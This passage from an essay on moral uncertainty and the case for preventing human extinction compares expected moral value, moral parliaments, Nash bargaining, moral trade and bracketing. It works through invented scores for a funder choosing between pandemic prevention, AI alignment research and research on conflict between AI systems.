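Critical-level views also have unlimited stakes, but they are easy to combine. Greaves and Ord show that credence in several of them has the same effect as credence in one view with an averaged critical level. For example, 40% credence in the total view, whose critical level is zero, and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10 together have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 2. Greaves and Ord expect the welfare of future lives to be above any such average, so the combined view would still favor preventing extinction. They acknowledge that this could reverse if future lives are mediocre.

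With very short lives, a view with a tiny share of the credence could outweigh the total view itself. In the earlier example, a million happy hours divided among a million short-lived copies of minds were worth about +114 on the total view and −10 million at a critical level of 10. With 99% credence in the total view and 1% in the critical-level view, the expected moral value of these lives is about −100,000.

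Lexical views can have even more influence. On the lexical negative view, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering. If a unit of happiness has the same value on this view as on the total view, then suffering is infinitely worse on the lexical view than on the total view. Any nonzero credence in the lexical view then makes it wrong to prevent extinction if survival would add suffering.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss the same problem with the example of a man who can save ten lives by lying and has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If lying is infinitely bad on that theory, he must let the ten people die. But he should also give some credence to a theory on which letting them die is infinitely bad. Both options then have some chance of infinite badness, and their expected values are undefined. Similarly, someone with a little credence in both the lexical negative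 view and an absolute duty to keep humanity alive would get no answer about extinction.

One of their responses is to change the scale. They write each option's value as a pair of numbers, with the second number only breaking ties in the first, and on one version of utilitarianism they count saving lives in the first number. We can treat the lexical negative view in the same way by assuming that it agrees with the total view about the value of suffering rather than the value of happiness. Preventing extinction in the three-future example is then worth (746, 0) on the total view and (−48, 794) on the lexical view, so it has positive expected value if credence in the total view is more than about 6% of credence in the lexical view. Someone who is unsure which scale is right needs only that much credence in the version of the total view whose values go in the first number. The lexical view then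 no longer automatically determines the result, but the scale was chosen partly because it gives a more acceptable answer.

### Is this a reason to reject expected moral value?

Many people will think that a method must be wrong if it lets a view they consider 99% likely to be false decide what they do. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with this reaction, and agree that a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not rule anyone's decisions. But nobody should have much credence in that idea, whereas the total view is a serious contender that many specialists accept, and Greaves and Ord suggest a credence of at least 1%. They therefore think the case for preventing extinction is more like the case for home insurance than like Pascal's mugging. Most people also already think extinction would be very bad, so the verdict isn't repugnant in itself.

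The repugnant conclusion is a harder case. If a person has any credence in the total view, and the average critical level is close to zero, then for any world full of flourishing people, some enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living has higher expected moral value. Greaves and Ord reply that this result is easier to accept than the original conclusion, because on most other views the flourishing world is only modestly better, while on the total view it is vastly worse. They concede that the case resembles Pascal's mugging, and that it may justify changing the method for extreme stakes and tiny probabilities.

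Credence in negative views doesn't remove the problem. If each of those lives contained 50 units of happiness and 49 of suffering, adding them would be bad in expectation if credence in the absolute negative view were just over 1/49 of credence in the total view. But the lives could instead be slightly pleasant and contain no suffering, and then adding them wouldn't be bad on the absolute negative view.

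MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer the general complaint about swamping with an example from physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Even at a low probability, that hypothesis deserved to influence the decision heavily until calculations ruled it out. Nobody would have reduced its influence by pretending that the end of the world would be less bad if Teller was right. They argue that if maximising expected value goes wrong with extremely small probabilities, it does so in physics as well as ethics, and the same solution should work for both.

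Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the available solutions will carry over. One solution limits how much any outcome can count. Suppose the limit is 100, and someone has 49% credence in a view on which an act is better than the alternative by 100,000 and 51% in a view on which it is worse by 10,000. Both differences then count as about 100, so the second view wins on its slightly higher credence, despite its much smaller stake. Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to impose a limit, and the possibility that there should be none makes the huge stakes matter again.

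Another proposal is to ignore any theory we know to be false. We may know that a mugger who promises astronomical rewards is lying, but Baker argues that we don't know the total view is false. The problem is worse on the universal scale, because every moral theory has versions that rank options identically but make everything a million or a trillion times as important. We can't distinguish these versions by ordinary ethical arguments, so we have only intuition to keep our credence in the extreme ones low.

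Normalisation prevents swamping, but Baker thinks it does so by ignoring real differences in importance. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding views about helping the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion of taking it easy. Singer's view should surely have more influence on how this person spends money, yet normalisation gives the two equal weight. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can also recommend a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value on every theory the person has any credence in.

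Baker concludes that expected moral value is much less plausible than rivals that avoid fanaticism, such as bargaining between views. This criticism is strongest for lexical views and the inflated versions of other theories, where tiny credences determine the result. It is weaker for the total view and the main negative views, which many people can't confidently dismiss. For these views, the more serious problem is that the sign of an intervention's expected value can depend on the scale used to compare them, and nobody knows how to choose that scale.

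In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins attributes both problems to taking each option's value directly from a moral theory. He would instead ask how strongly the person choosing would want the option if the theory were true. Those desires are easier to compare because they all belong to one person. But two people with the same credences and forecasts could then reach opposite conclusions about extinction if they respond differently to the same theory.

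Some views don't provide the numbers that the method needs. Greaves and Ord leave out views whose rankings are incomplete or cyclic, which excludes many versions of the procreation asymmetry. On versions that accept Broome's "greedy" neutrality, for example, survival can't simply be assigned a value of zero. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, goes further and argues that expected moral value is undefined under very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is.

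## How else can one act when the views disagree?

Most alternatives to expected moral value try to avoid needing a common scale for the views. To compare these alternatives, suppose a funder has 60% credence in the total view and 40% in the absolute negative view, and can spend a fixed budget on three kinds of work: pandemic prevention, AI alignment research with careful precautions against near misses, and research on preventing destructive conflict between AI systems. The table gives invented scores for the value of spending the whole budget on each.

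| Use of the whole budget | Total view | Absolute negative view |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic prevention | 100 | −60 |
| Careful alignment | 80 | 60 |
| Conflict between AI systems | 20 | 100 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Each view has its own scale, so a point in one column may not be worth the same as a point in the other. The negative scores are based on the assumptions that preventing pandemics makes space settlement more likely and that careful alignment prevents more suffering than it risks. Spending half the budget on an intervention has half the effect of spending all of it.

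A funder who maximizes expected moral value would choose careful alignment if one point on the negative view is worth between 0.25 and 2.25 points on the total view. Below that range the funder would choose pandemic prevention, and above it, conflict research.

### Following the most credible view

The simplest rule, "my favourite theory", is to do whatever the most credible view recommends. The funder then spends everything on pandemic prevention, despite having 40% credence that this does harm.

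The rule needs no common scale, but its result depends on how finely we divide theories. Suppose the funder's 60% credence in the total view is divided equally among three versions that differ over how much an insect's welfare matters. Each version gets 20%, so the negative view becomes the favourite and the whole budget goes to conflict research, even though the funder is still 60% confident that pandemic prevention is best. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give a starker case, in which someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread over ten versions, and 10% in egoism would have to act as an egoist under the rule.

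A related rule, "my favourite option", picks whichever option is most likely to be permissible. Its result doesn't depend on how we count theories, but it ignores how much is at stake on each of them. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira choosing between a pork pie, pasta with clams and a lentil curry, which she would enjoy in that order. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30% in one that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. She would choose the pie under "my favourite theory" and the pasta under "my favourite option", since the pasta has a 50% chance of being permissible. The curry has only a 30% chance because two of the utilitarian views require a tastier dinner, but choosing it would be only a slight mistake on those views.

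For the funder, careful alignment is second best on both views. If only the best option is permissible, careful alignment has no chance of being permissible.

### Splitting the budget by credence

Another response is to divide the money among the views according to one's credence in each. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) call this "Proportionality" in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Someone torn between a theory that favors deworming distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens would give to both. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, adopted a similar policy of "worldview diversification", which allocates money to several combinations of moral and factual beliefs.

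Our funder would spend 60% on pandemic prevention and 40% on conflict research. This split scores 68 on the total view but only 4 on the negative view, where the pandemic work's 36 points of harm nearly cancel the conflict research's 40 points of good.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case where donations to opposing causes cancel completely. Jane is equally torn between the total view and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility charity, which scores 10 on the total view and −10 on anti-natalism, or a contraception charity, which has the opposite scores. Giving half her savings to each is no better on either view than throwing the money away. Funding bed nets against malaria instead would score 3 on both.

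Choosing how to spend each half of the budget in light of how the other half is spent doesn't help. The total view favors spending its half on fertility however the anti-natalist half is spent, and the anti-natalist view likewise favors spending its half on contraception. Parfit called this kind of situation an "Each-We Dilemma". The outcome is better on both views only if a binding agreement commits both halves to bed nets.

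Other choices can't be divided at all, such as whether a funder should support a moratorium on AI. Some compromises are also worse than committing fully to either option. In another of their cases, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft completely saves the animals inside it, but partly blocking both lets them all drown.

### A moral parliament

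Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He offered this as a metaphor and left many details open. Newberry and Ord develop the idea and treat it as a family of methods, because the outcome depends on the voting rule. Our funder's parliament would have 60 delegates for the total view and 40 for the negative view.

| Voting rule | Result |
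|---|---|
| Most votes wins, with no deals | Pandemic prevention, by 60 to 40 |
| Approve anything better than spending nothing | Alignment and conflict research tie, with 100 votes each |
| Score each option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | Alignment, with 75 points to 60 for pandemics and 40 for conflict |
| Proportional chances, after bargaining | Alignment |

The first rule gives a majority complete control. Having each view score the options from 0 to 1 is equivalent to using expected moral value with each view's range normalized. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer the last rule, proportional chances voting. Under this rule, an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority before the vote.

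Without a deal, the funder's delegates would face a 60% chance of funding pandemic prevention and a 40% chance of funding conflict research. The expected scores under the two views would be 68 and 4, the same as for the split budget. Alignment scores higher under both, at 80 and 60, so all 100 delegates should agree to vote for it.

A real lottery could sometimes select an option that almost nobody supported. Newberry and Ord avoid this by supposing that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they don't.

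They also argue that the parliament is better than expected moral value at finding compromises. If we plot each option's scores on the two views, a parliament could select a point below the line joining two extreme options, which expected moral value can never do, however we weigh the views. This advantage is doubtful for a funder who can split the money. A compromise that scored 55 and 15 would lie below the line between pandemic prevention and conflict research, but dividing the budget equally between those two would score higher on both views, at 60 and 20.

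The parliament's preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose three equally credible views rank three options as A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament makes each decision separately, it can end up with a series of choices that every view ranks below some other series. It could avoid this by settling a lifetime of decisions at once, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using the parliament for decisions that seem important and well defined. They think cyclic preferences are almost unavoidable if the parliament is to prevent views with tiny credences and enormous stakes from dominating its decisions.

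### Bargaining and the point of disagreement

The parliament leaves open which deal the delegates would strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, answer this with a solution from the mathematician John Nash. For our funder, it selects the option that maximizes

(gain on the total view)^0.6 × (gain on the negative view)^0.4,

where each gain is measured from the "disagreement point", the result if the views fail to agree. The exponents are the funder's credences. Multiplying every score on one view by 1,000 multiplies this product by the same amount for every option, so the choice stays the same. The method therefore needs no common scale, and a view can't gain influence just by declaring that everything matters enormously.

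However, someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including doing nothing, a lottery that selects each view's preferred option with probability equal to the credence in that view, and the worst result for each view among the options worth considering. They find no uniquely compelling choice. The table shows the formula's recommendations for our funder, first when careful alignment is unavailable and then when all three options are available.

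| If the views don't agree | Pandemics and conflict only | All three options |
|---|---|---|
| Each view spends its share | 60% pandemics, 40% conflict | 96% alignment, 4% pandemics |
| Nobody spends anything | 27.5% pandemics, 72.5% conflict | All alignment |
| Everything goes to pandemic prevention | All pandemics | All pandemics |

In the middle row, the negative view gets most of the money despite having only 40% of the credence. On that view, spending nothing is better than spending mostly on pandemics, so its representative can refuse a deal that does the latter. The last row might describe a funder whose default is to repeat last year's grants. If those grants were already the best on one view, no change would be an improvement on both views, and the funder would keep making the same grants indefinitely.

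Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a "moral marketplace", in which each view gets a share of the budget equal to its credence. If there is no deal, each share goes where its view recommends. They leave out the exponents because credence already determines the shares. Their version gives everything to alignment on our funder's numbers and everything to bed nets in Jane's case.

The result of bargaining also depends on how many decisions we consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between funding help for homeless people and funding extinction risk reduction. She is equally torn between the total view, on which the funding choice matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing matters much more. If she bargains over both choices together, the result is to let the two die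 and fund extinction risk reduction, so each view determines the choice it treats as more important. If she bargains over them separately, the result is to toss a coin each time. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should bargain over every plan she is capable of deciding on now, which includes plans covering both choices. A funder could likewise bargain over a year's grants at once, but the result would still depend on how far ahead the funder can plan.

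Another objection is that the formula treats splitting the budget 60–40 as no better than a lottery with a 60% chance of spending it all on pandemics and a 40% chance of spending it all on conflict. Few people who like splitting their donations would be equally happy to let a lottery decide where the whole amount goes.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected moral value. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were more favorable in the paper's 2024 published version, concluding that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. Like expected moral value, bargaining can't represent views that don't assign numbers to options, such as many versions of the procreation asymmetry.

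### A simulated parliament

The research organization Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool to let people compare these methods. The user chooses worldviews and assigns delegates to each. A worldview is a set of weights between 0 and 1 for considerations such as the welfare of different species, the interests of future people, preventing bad things compared with creating good ones, and attitudes to risk. The tool also includes 19 hypothetical charitable projects, each with a profile of whom it benefits and how, a "scale" for how much good it would do if it succeeded, and probabilities of failing or backfiring. The tool combines these figures to score every project on every worldview, then applies the decision method the user selects.

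In one example, Rethink Priorities filled the parliament with delegates meant to represent the effective altruism movement, and gave it three projects each in global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes.

| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Preventing catastrophes |
| Expected moral value | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
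| Approval voting | Spread widely, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining or moral marketplace | Spread most widely of all |

The delegates were the same every time, so these differences come entirely from the method. Some of the spreading of the budget across projects comes from assuming that each extra dollar does less good than the last, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption. Ranked-choice voting always picks a single winner because the delegates rank projects rather than ways of dividing the budget.

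The choice can also depend on forecasts of a project's scale. The Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, it did poorly under expected moral value, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When its scale was increased tenfold, the first two methods favored it, but approval voting still did not. The increase made no difference to person-affecting delegates, who give no weight to future people however many there are.

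These results show how the methods behave, but they are poor evidence about where real money should go. Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly so that the worldviews would rank projects in intuitive ways, and its researchers found it hard to agree on many of the settings.

### How many people hold each view?

The delegates in that example came from a 2019 survey that asked people in the effective altruism movement which moral view they identified with most. According to Rethink Priorities, about 67% chose utilitarianism, 12% another form of consequentialism, 8% virtue ethics and 3.5% deontology, which bases morality on duties and rules. The other 9.5% chose something else. Among the utilitarians, 58% leaned toward the classical version, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, and 25% toward a negative one. Classical utilitarians made up about 39% of everyone surveyed,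 and negative utilitarians about 17%.

If only those two groups had seats, the total view would have about 70% of them, counting all the classical utilitarians as its supporters. In our funder's case, that is close to the 75% above which the total view's delegates would refuse to spend everything on alignment, because they would expect more than 80 points from the lottery. They could still accept a mixture. With 80% of the seats, for example, splitting the budget equally between alignment and pandemic prevention would score 90 for the total view and 0 for the other view, while the lottery would score 84 and −28.

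The survey asked people to pick one label, so it doesn't show how uncertain they were. Members of this movement are also far more utilitarian than most people. Mogensen's impression is that few philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, and Greaves and Ord say that many specialists accept the total view, but they give no counts.

Experiments with the public suggest that many people hold a view in between. In the studies by Caviola and colleagues, the typical answer ranged from about three happy people for every unhappy one to 100, depending on the question. Taken as weights on suffering, these answers fall on both sides of the break-even weight in the example with three futures. A parliament based on public opinion could therefore support or oppose preventing extinction, depending on how pollsters worded the question.

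The number of people who hold a view is at most indirect evidence that it is true, though it matters directly when the bargaining partners are real people. Gloor suggests a way to connect a view's popularity to its credibility. If people who think carefully about population ethics tend to end up with one of a few views, everyone could agree to support the work those views favor, weighted by how often people reach each one. Nobody would then have to settle the question alone, but this approach needs evidence about what people believe after long reflection, which a survey of first reactions can't supply.

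### Trades between people

Two donors with different values can make the same kind of deal as two imaginary delegates. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines that Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher the same amount to a campaign for gun control. Since their donations would roughly cancel out, both would prefer that all the money go to Oxfam.

The trade doesn't require equal donations. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 and give the rest to gun control. The trade can also work when the donors disagree about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value the two $1,000 donations together the same as $500 to their own side, so they should trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

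We can replace our uncertain funder with two confident ones who have equal budgets. If one holds the total view and funds pandemic prevention, while the other holds the absolute negative view and funds conflict research, their combined work scores 120 on the total view and 40 on the negative view. If both fund careful alignment instead, it scores 160 and 120.

Ord identifies two problems of trust. The first is whether the other person will keep their side of the deal. Donors can show each other receipts or put up money that they lose if they cheat. These safeguards are especially important for consequentialists, because under most forms of consequentialism it is right to break a deal when nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at risk. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself may be a better trading partner.

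The second problem is harder, because it concerns what the other person would have done without the deal. The first funder may have been about to switch to alignment anyway. Receipts can't show this, and people may not even know what they themselves would have done. Ord thinks the problem is smallest for short deals between friends or people of known character.

Trade also invites extortion. A donor could announce a plan to fund something the other side considers terrible, just to be paid to drop it. If the tactic works, more people will try it, and the outcome could be worse on both the total view and the negative view than if nobody traded. Funders could protect themselves by paying only for changes from a person's established record of giving, but this would exclude newcomers with honest intentions.

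Moral trade has had limited success. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of people offer to swap votes. For example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before it made any trades.

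### Gloor's portfolio and offsetting

Gloor applies the idea of compromise to a whole portfolio of projects. For people who are unsure how much priority to give to preventing suffering, he recommends mostly work that is valuable both to those who hope for a vast, happy future and to those who mainly fear a terrible one. His candidates include AI safety with care to avoid the worst failures, AI policy and strategy, international cooperation, better decision-making in institutions, and wider concern for nonhuman minds. Preventing extinction from causes other than AI gets a place if someone leans toward the more hopeful views or thinks there are exceptionally good opportunities. (Wider moral concern may be a less secure choice than it looks, given the danger that it leads people to create more minds.)

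Gloor thinks a project can be worth funding if it does slight harm on one view and much more good on another. But he suggests using work aimed at s-risks to offset some of the harm that common ways of reducing extinction risk may do on suffering-focused views.

To offset the harm from pandemic prevention completely by funding conflict research, our funder would have to spend 37.5% of the budget on the research. That package would score 70 on the total view and 0 on the negative view. Splitting the budget equally between pandemic prevention and careful alignment would also score 0 on the negative view, but 90 on the total view. So the offset that loses the least on the total view isn't necessarily the project that scores highest on the negative view. Spending everything on alignment would lower the total-view score from 90 to 80 but raise the negative-view score from 0 to 60, which makes offsetting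 look like a second-best form of compromise.

An offset also requires an estimate of the harm, and on suffering-focused views it is unclear whether pandemic prevention is harmful or beneficial overall. If it is harmless, the funder has paid for an unnecessary offset, though conflict research may still have been worth funding anyway.

### Choosing only what no credible view opposes

The most cautious rule is to fund only work that is better than doing nothing on every credible view. For our funder, careful alignment and conflict research both meet this standard, but pandemic prevention does not.

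Few projects would pass if the funder counted more views as credible. A presentist would object to conflict research if the money could have helped people alive today, and even on the absolute negative view, alignment research passes only if near misses are rare enough. One credible view is enough to rule out a project, however small the harm and however low the credence in that view. Lowering the cut-off for credibility from 5% to 1% credence could therefore eliminate most of a portfolio.

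The rule also treats doing nothing as safe, although on the total view a funder who leaves a preventable extinction risk in place allows an enormous loss. A weaker version would exclude an option only if some alternative is better on every view. This version is hard to dispute, but it excludes none of our funder's three projects, because each either beats the others on at least one view or is a better compromise than a mixture of the other two.

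Judging packages of projects instead of single projects makes the strict rule less restrictive. The equal mixture of pandemic prevention and alignment does no harm on the negative view and a great deal of good on the total view, but it would fail if alignment scored 59 instead of 60 on the negative view. Nobody can forecast the effects of alignment research that precisely. A funder who can't tell whether alignment scores +60 or −20 on the negative view also can't tell whether it passes on its own.

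## What if the sign is unclear even on a single view?

A funder could settle every question in population ethics and still not know whether a project does good or harm. In the example with three futures, survival had an 80% chance of leading to the large, good future B and a 20% chance of leading to the large, bad future C. Nobody has evidence that precise, so suppose we can say only that the chance of C is between 10% and 90%. The table gives the value, in hundredths of a unit, of moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival.

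| Chance that survival leads to C | Total view | Suffering counts 10 times as much | Absolute negative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +863 | +602 | −29 |
| 20% | +746 | +314 | −48 |
| 50% | +395 | −550 | −105 |
| 90% | −73 | −1,702 | −181 |

On the total view, preventing extinction is very good at the low end of the range for the chance of C and slightly bad at the high end, and the sign changes at about 84%. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the sign changes at about 31%, so even a range from 20% to 40% includes chances at which preventing extinction is good and chances at which it is bad. On the absolute negative view, survival is bad across the whole range, but only because the example leaves out any suffering that humanity might relieve elsewhere.

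### Two kinds of cluelessness

Philosophers call this cluelessness. Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes a harmless kind from a serious one. Helping an old lady across the road illustrates the harmless kind. It delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. Such effects probably matter far more than the help itself, and we can't expect them to cancel out, because the sum of many random steps tends to drift further from zero as the steps accumulate. But we should give equal credence to helping leading to a dictator and to walking past leading to one, so these possibilities don't affect which act has the higher expected value.

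Complex cluelessness, the serious kind, arises when we have some reasons to think one act's long-run effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets, which save children from malaria and probably also change the size of the population for generations. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so we can't assume they balance.

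Preventing extinction fits this description well. Part of the case for survival rests on what powerful agents will probably want, and part of the case against it rests on how people treat farmed animals. If we treat the two sides as even, the answer depends on what we take to be equally likely. If B and C are equally likely, survival is worth +395 on the total view. If instead our evidence about the future's total value is symmetrical, which Kruus calls "strong axiological cluelessness", the distant future adds nothing to the expected value of preventing extinction, which is then less cost-effective than some global health charities.

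Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probabilities, such as the range from 10% to 90%, rather than a single one. One option is then clearly better than another only if it has higher expected value on every probability in the set.

How wide the range should be is disputed. Kruus collects evidence that forecasts of many kinds become unreliable within decades. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic experts, for instance, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. This is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions about the year 3000, but a weaker reason to distrust broad claims, such as that more agents will want to create bliss than agony.

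Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2021 that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for prioritising the long-term future. They doubted, for example, that any reasonable range includes the estimate that spending $100 on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues find this overconfident, because even a project with a clearly good aim can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. If we knew that the chance of C was 20%, but a project might make extinction anywhere from one percentage point less likely to half a point more likely, its value on the total view would still range from +746 to −373.

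### Acting on a best guess

One response is to pick the most reasonable single probability and maximise expected value as usual. Someone who holds the total view and settles on 50% should prevent extinction. Supporters point out that we have to choose something, and that precise forecasts have tended to lead to better decisions than vague ones.

The main objection is that the number is arbitrary. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that being forced to choose doesn't give us a reason to think that one option has better consequences. We trust good forecasters because they have made many predictions and found out whether they were right, and nobody has done that for the value of civilisations in space. So a hunch that the chance of C is 50% is just one more piece of weak evidence to weigh against the rest.

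This objection is strongest when reasonable guesses fall on both sides of the break-even point. A total utilitarian who thinks 30% and 60% are reasonable, but 85% is not, doesn't need to choose between 30% and 60%, because both are on the side where survival is better.

### Treating the options as incomparable

DiGiovanni goes much further and argues that we have no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other, including doing nothing. To have such a reason, we would need some grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would give one act the higher expected value. On this view, our picture of the distant future is too coarse for that, and it leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of. Honesty and compassion could still guide us, since they don't depend on the total consequences of what we do, but they wouldn't help someone who cares only about total welfare.

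What a person may do in this situation depends on the rule for choosing. Greaves compares three, which give different answers about whether to fund work against extinction when the sign is open:

- On a liberal rule, funding it and not funding it are both permissible, because neither is worse on every probability in the range.
- On a restrictive rule, neither is permissible, because each is worse on some probability.
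- On a "supervaluational" rule, there is no fact about which of them is permissible.

Greaves thinks the last rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. The liberal rule suggests we might as well treat the options as equally good, but we don't agonise over options we know to be equally good. But Greaves also questions how serious the problem is. Choosing a degree, having a child and going to war all involve strong reasons on both sides and no formula for weighing them, and most people make such choices without feeling paralysed.

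DiGiovanni answers that we understand everyday choices better than efforts to improve the long-term future. We understand how a university degree affects a career and have seen many people choose one, whereas new considerations have repeatedly reversed people's views about how to improve the long-term future. DiGiovanni considers our understanding too coarse when the comparison seems to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is principled, but people can still disagree about whether a particular comparison fails it.

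The ends of the range are also as arbitrary as any single guess, because nobody can say whether our evidence supports an upper limit of 83% or 85% for the chance of C. If the limit is 83%, preventing extinction is worth at least +9 on the total view and so is clearly good. If it is 85%, the lowest value is about −15 and the options become incomparable.

Another worry is that people who find options incomparable can lose money for nothing. A funder might swap a $1 million pandemic grant for an alignment grant, and later swap that for a $900,000 pandemic grant. Neither swap is clearly a mistake, but the funder ends up with less of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues reply that we should judge whole plans and reject any plan whose outcome is worse than that of another available plan. This prevents the loss, but it means that options the funder has already passed up affect what they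 do next.

### Setting aside the unclear effects

Many people would rather ignore effects they can't assess and act on the ones they can. Kollin and colleagues develop this idea into a theory called bracketing. They illustrate it with a choice between buying bed nets and granting a critically ill child's wish. More children might cause the world to run out of resources. The probability of that is 30% if we grant the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if we buy the nets.

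| Expected value for | Bed nets | Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Critically ill child | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to +5 | +5 |
| Everyone | −60 to +15 | +6 |

The totals don't settle which is better. If we set aside future generations, the nets win by 10 to 1.

The simplest version of the theory, bottom-up bracketing, sets aside each beneficiary for whom the comparison is unclear. This can favor an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose the first option gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Bea or Cat, while the second gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bea and Cat the first would leave out. If we have no idea which of them each option would help, we set both aside and choose the first option for Ann's sake, although it produces 11 units and the second produces 20. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing,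 which relies on the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three people, so we choose the second option.

A total utilitarian who applies bracketing to extinction can end up with the same priorities as a presentist. They set aside the unclear value of everyone who would come later, and preventing extinction is still good because it saves people alive now, provided we can tell that the project lowers the risk. Kollin and colleagues conclude that the theory favors work with near-term benefits. That work could still include preventing extinction, since someone who expects a high risk from AI may think it saves present lives more cheaply than bed nets do.

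The most serious problem is how to divide up the beneficiaries. People who will exist under only one option are hard to compare across options, so Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. But the result can then depend on where we draw the borders. Suppose the resources would run out in the country where the malaria nets go, and we treat that country, present and future, as one region. We can't tell whether the nets would help or harm that region overall, so we set all of it aside, including the child the nets would save. Only the critically ill child remains, so we should grant the wish. DiGiovanni, who helped develop bracketing, also worries that there is no principled way to group effects.

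Bracketing can also rank options in a circle, because it may set aside different people in each comparison. Kollin and colleagues show that applying a version of it to whole plans never leads someone to trade an option for a strictly worse one, but they aren't confident they have found the best version.

### Choosing actions with fewer opposing effects

A funder could also look for projects whose effects mostly have the same sign. On the total view, shifting probability from C to B is worth +1,170 per percentage point, whatever the chance of C. Suppose a project shifts one point this way and also changes the chance of extinction by up to half a point in either direction. If the chance of C is between 10% and 90%, the side effect adds or subtracts at most about 430, so the project is good throughout that range.

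This works only if we know that the project makes the shift. If it might also move a full point from B to C, its sign is unclear again. DiGiovanni adds that an action can seem to have few opposing effects because nobody has looked for them, and that people may be more likely to notice possibilities they find interesting. Even promoting wisdom and cooperation could have harmful effects on competition between powerful AI systems, though one reader of DiGiovanni's essay doubted that the harms would outweigh the benefits.

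Saving money until the evidence improves avoids some mistakes, but it also leaves present risks in place and hands the decision to people who may spend the money badly. Looking for the option with fewer opposing effects is more useful for choosing between two similar projects, which probably share most of their unknown effects, than for comparing a pandemic fund with a savings account.

### Does survival keep our options open?

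Even if we can't tell whether humanity's future will be good, we might still want to prevent extinction, because our descendants will know more and can choose extinction later if the future looks bad, whereas extinction is almost impossible to undo. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in 2013, and MacAskill suggested in 2014 that humanity would always have the option of letting itself die out later.

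An option is valuable only if someone can and will use it well. Rozendal argues in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* that future people would need both the ability and the motivation to change course. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give similar conditions for a decision not to settle space. Our successors would need to be more than slightly wiser than we are, because they would have to find out what settlement would be like, care enough about the answer to give up large economic gains, and coordinate so well that no group goes ahead alone.

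Suppose that, in the three-future example, people heading for C have some chance of stopping before any of its happiness or suffering occurs, which leaves the same result as extinction. The table shows how much the value of a point of survival on the total view depends on that chance.

| Chance that people heading for C stop in time | If the chance of C is 10% | If the chance of C is 90% |
|---|---|---|
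| 0% | +863 | −73 |
| 5% | +864 | −64 |
| 50% | +873 | +13 |
| 80% | +878 | +64 |

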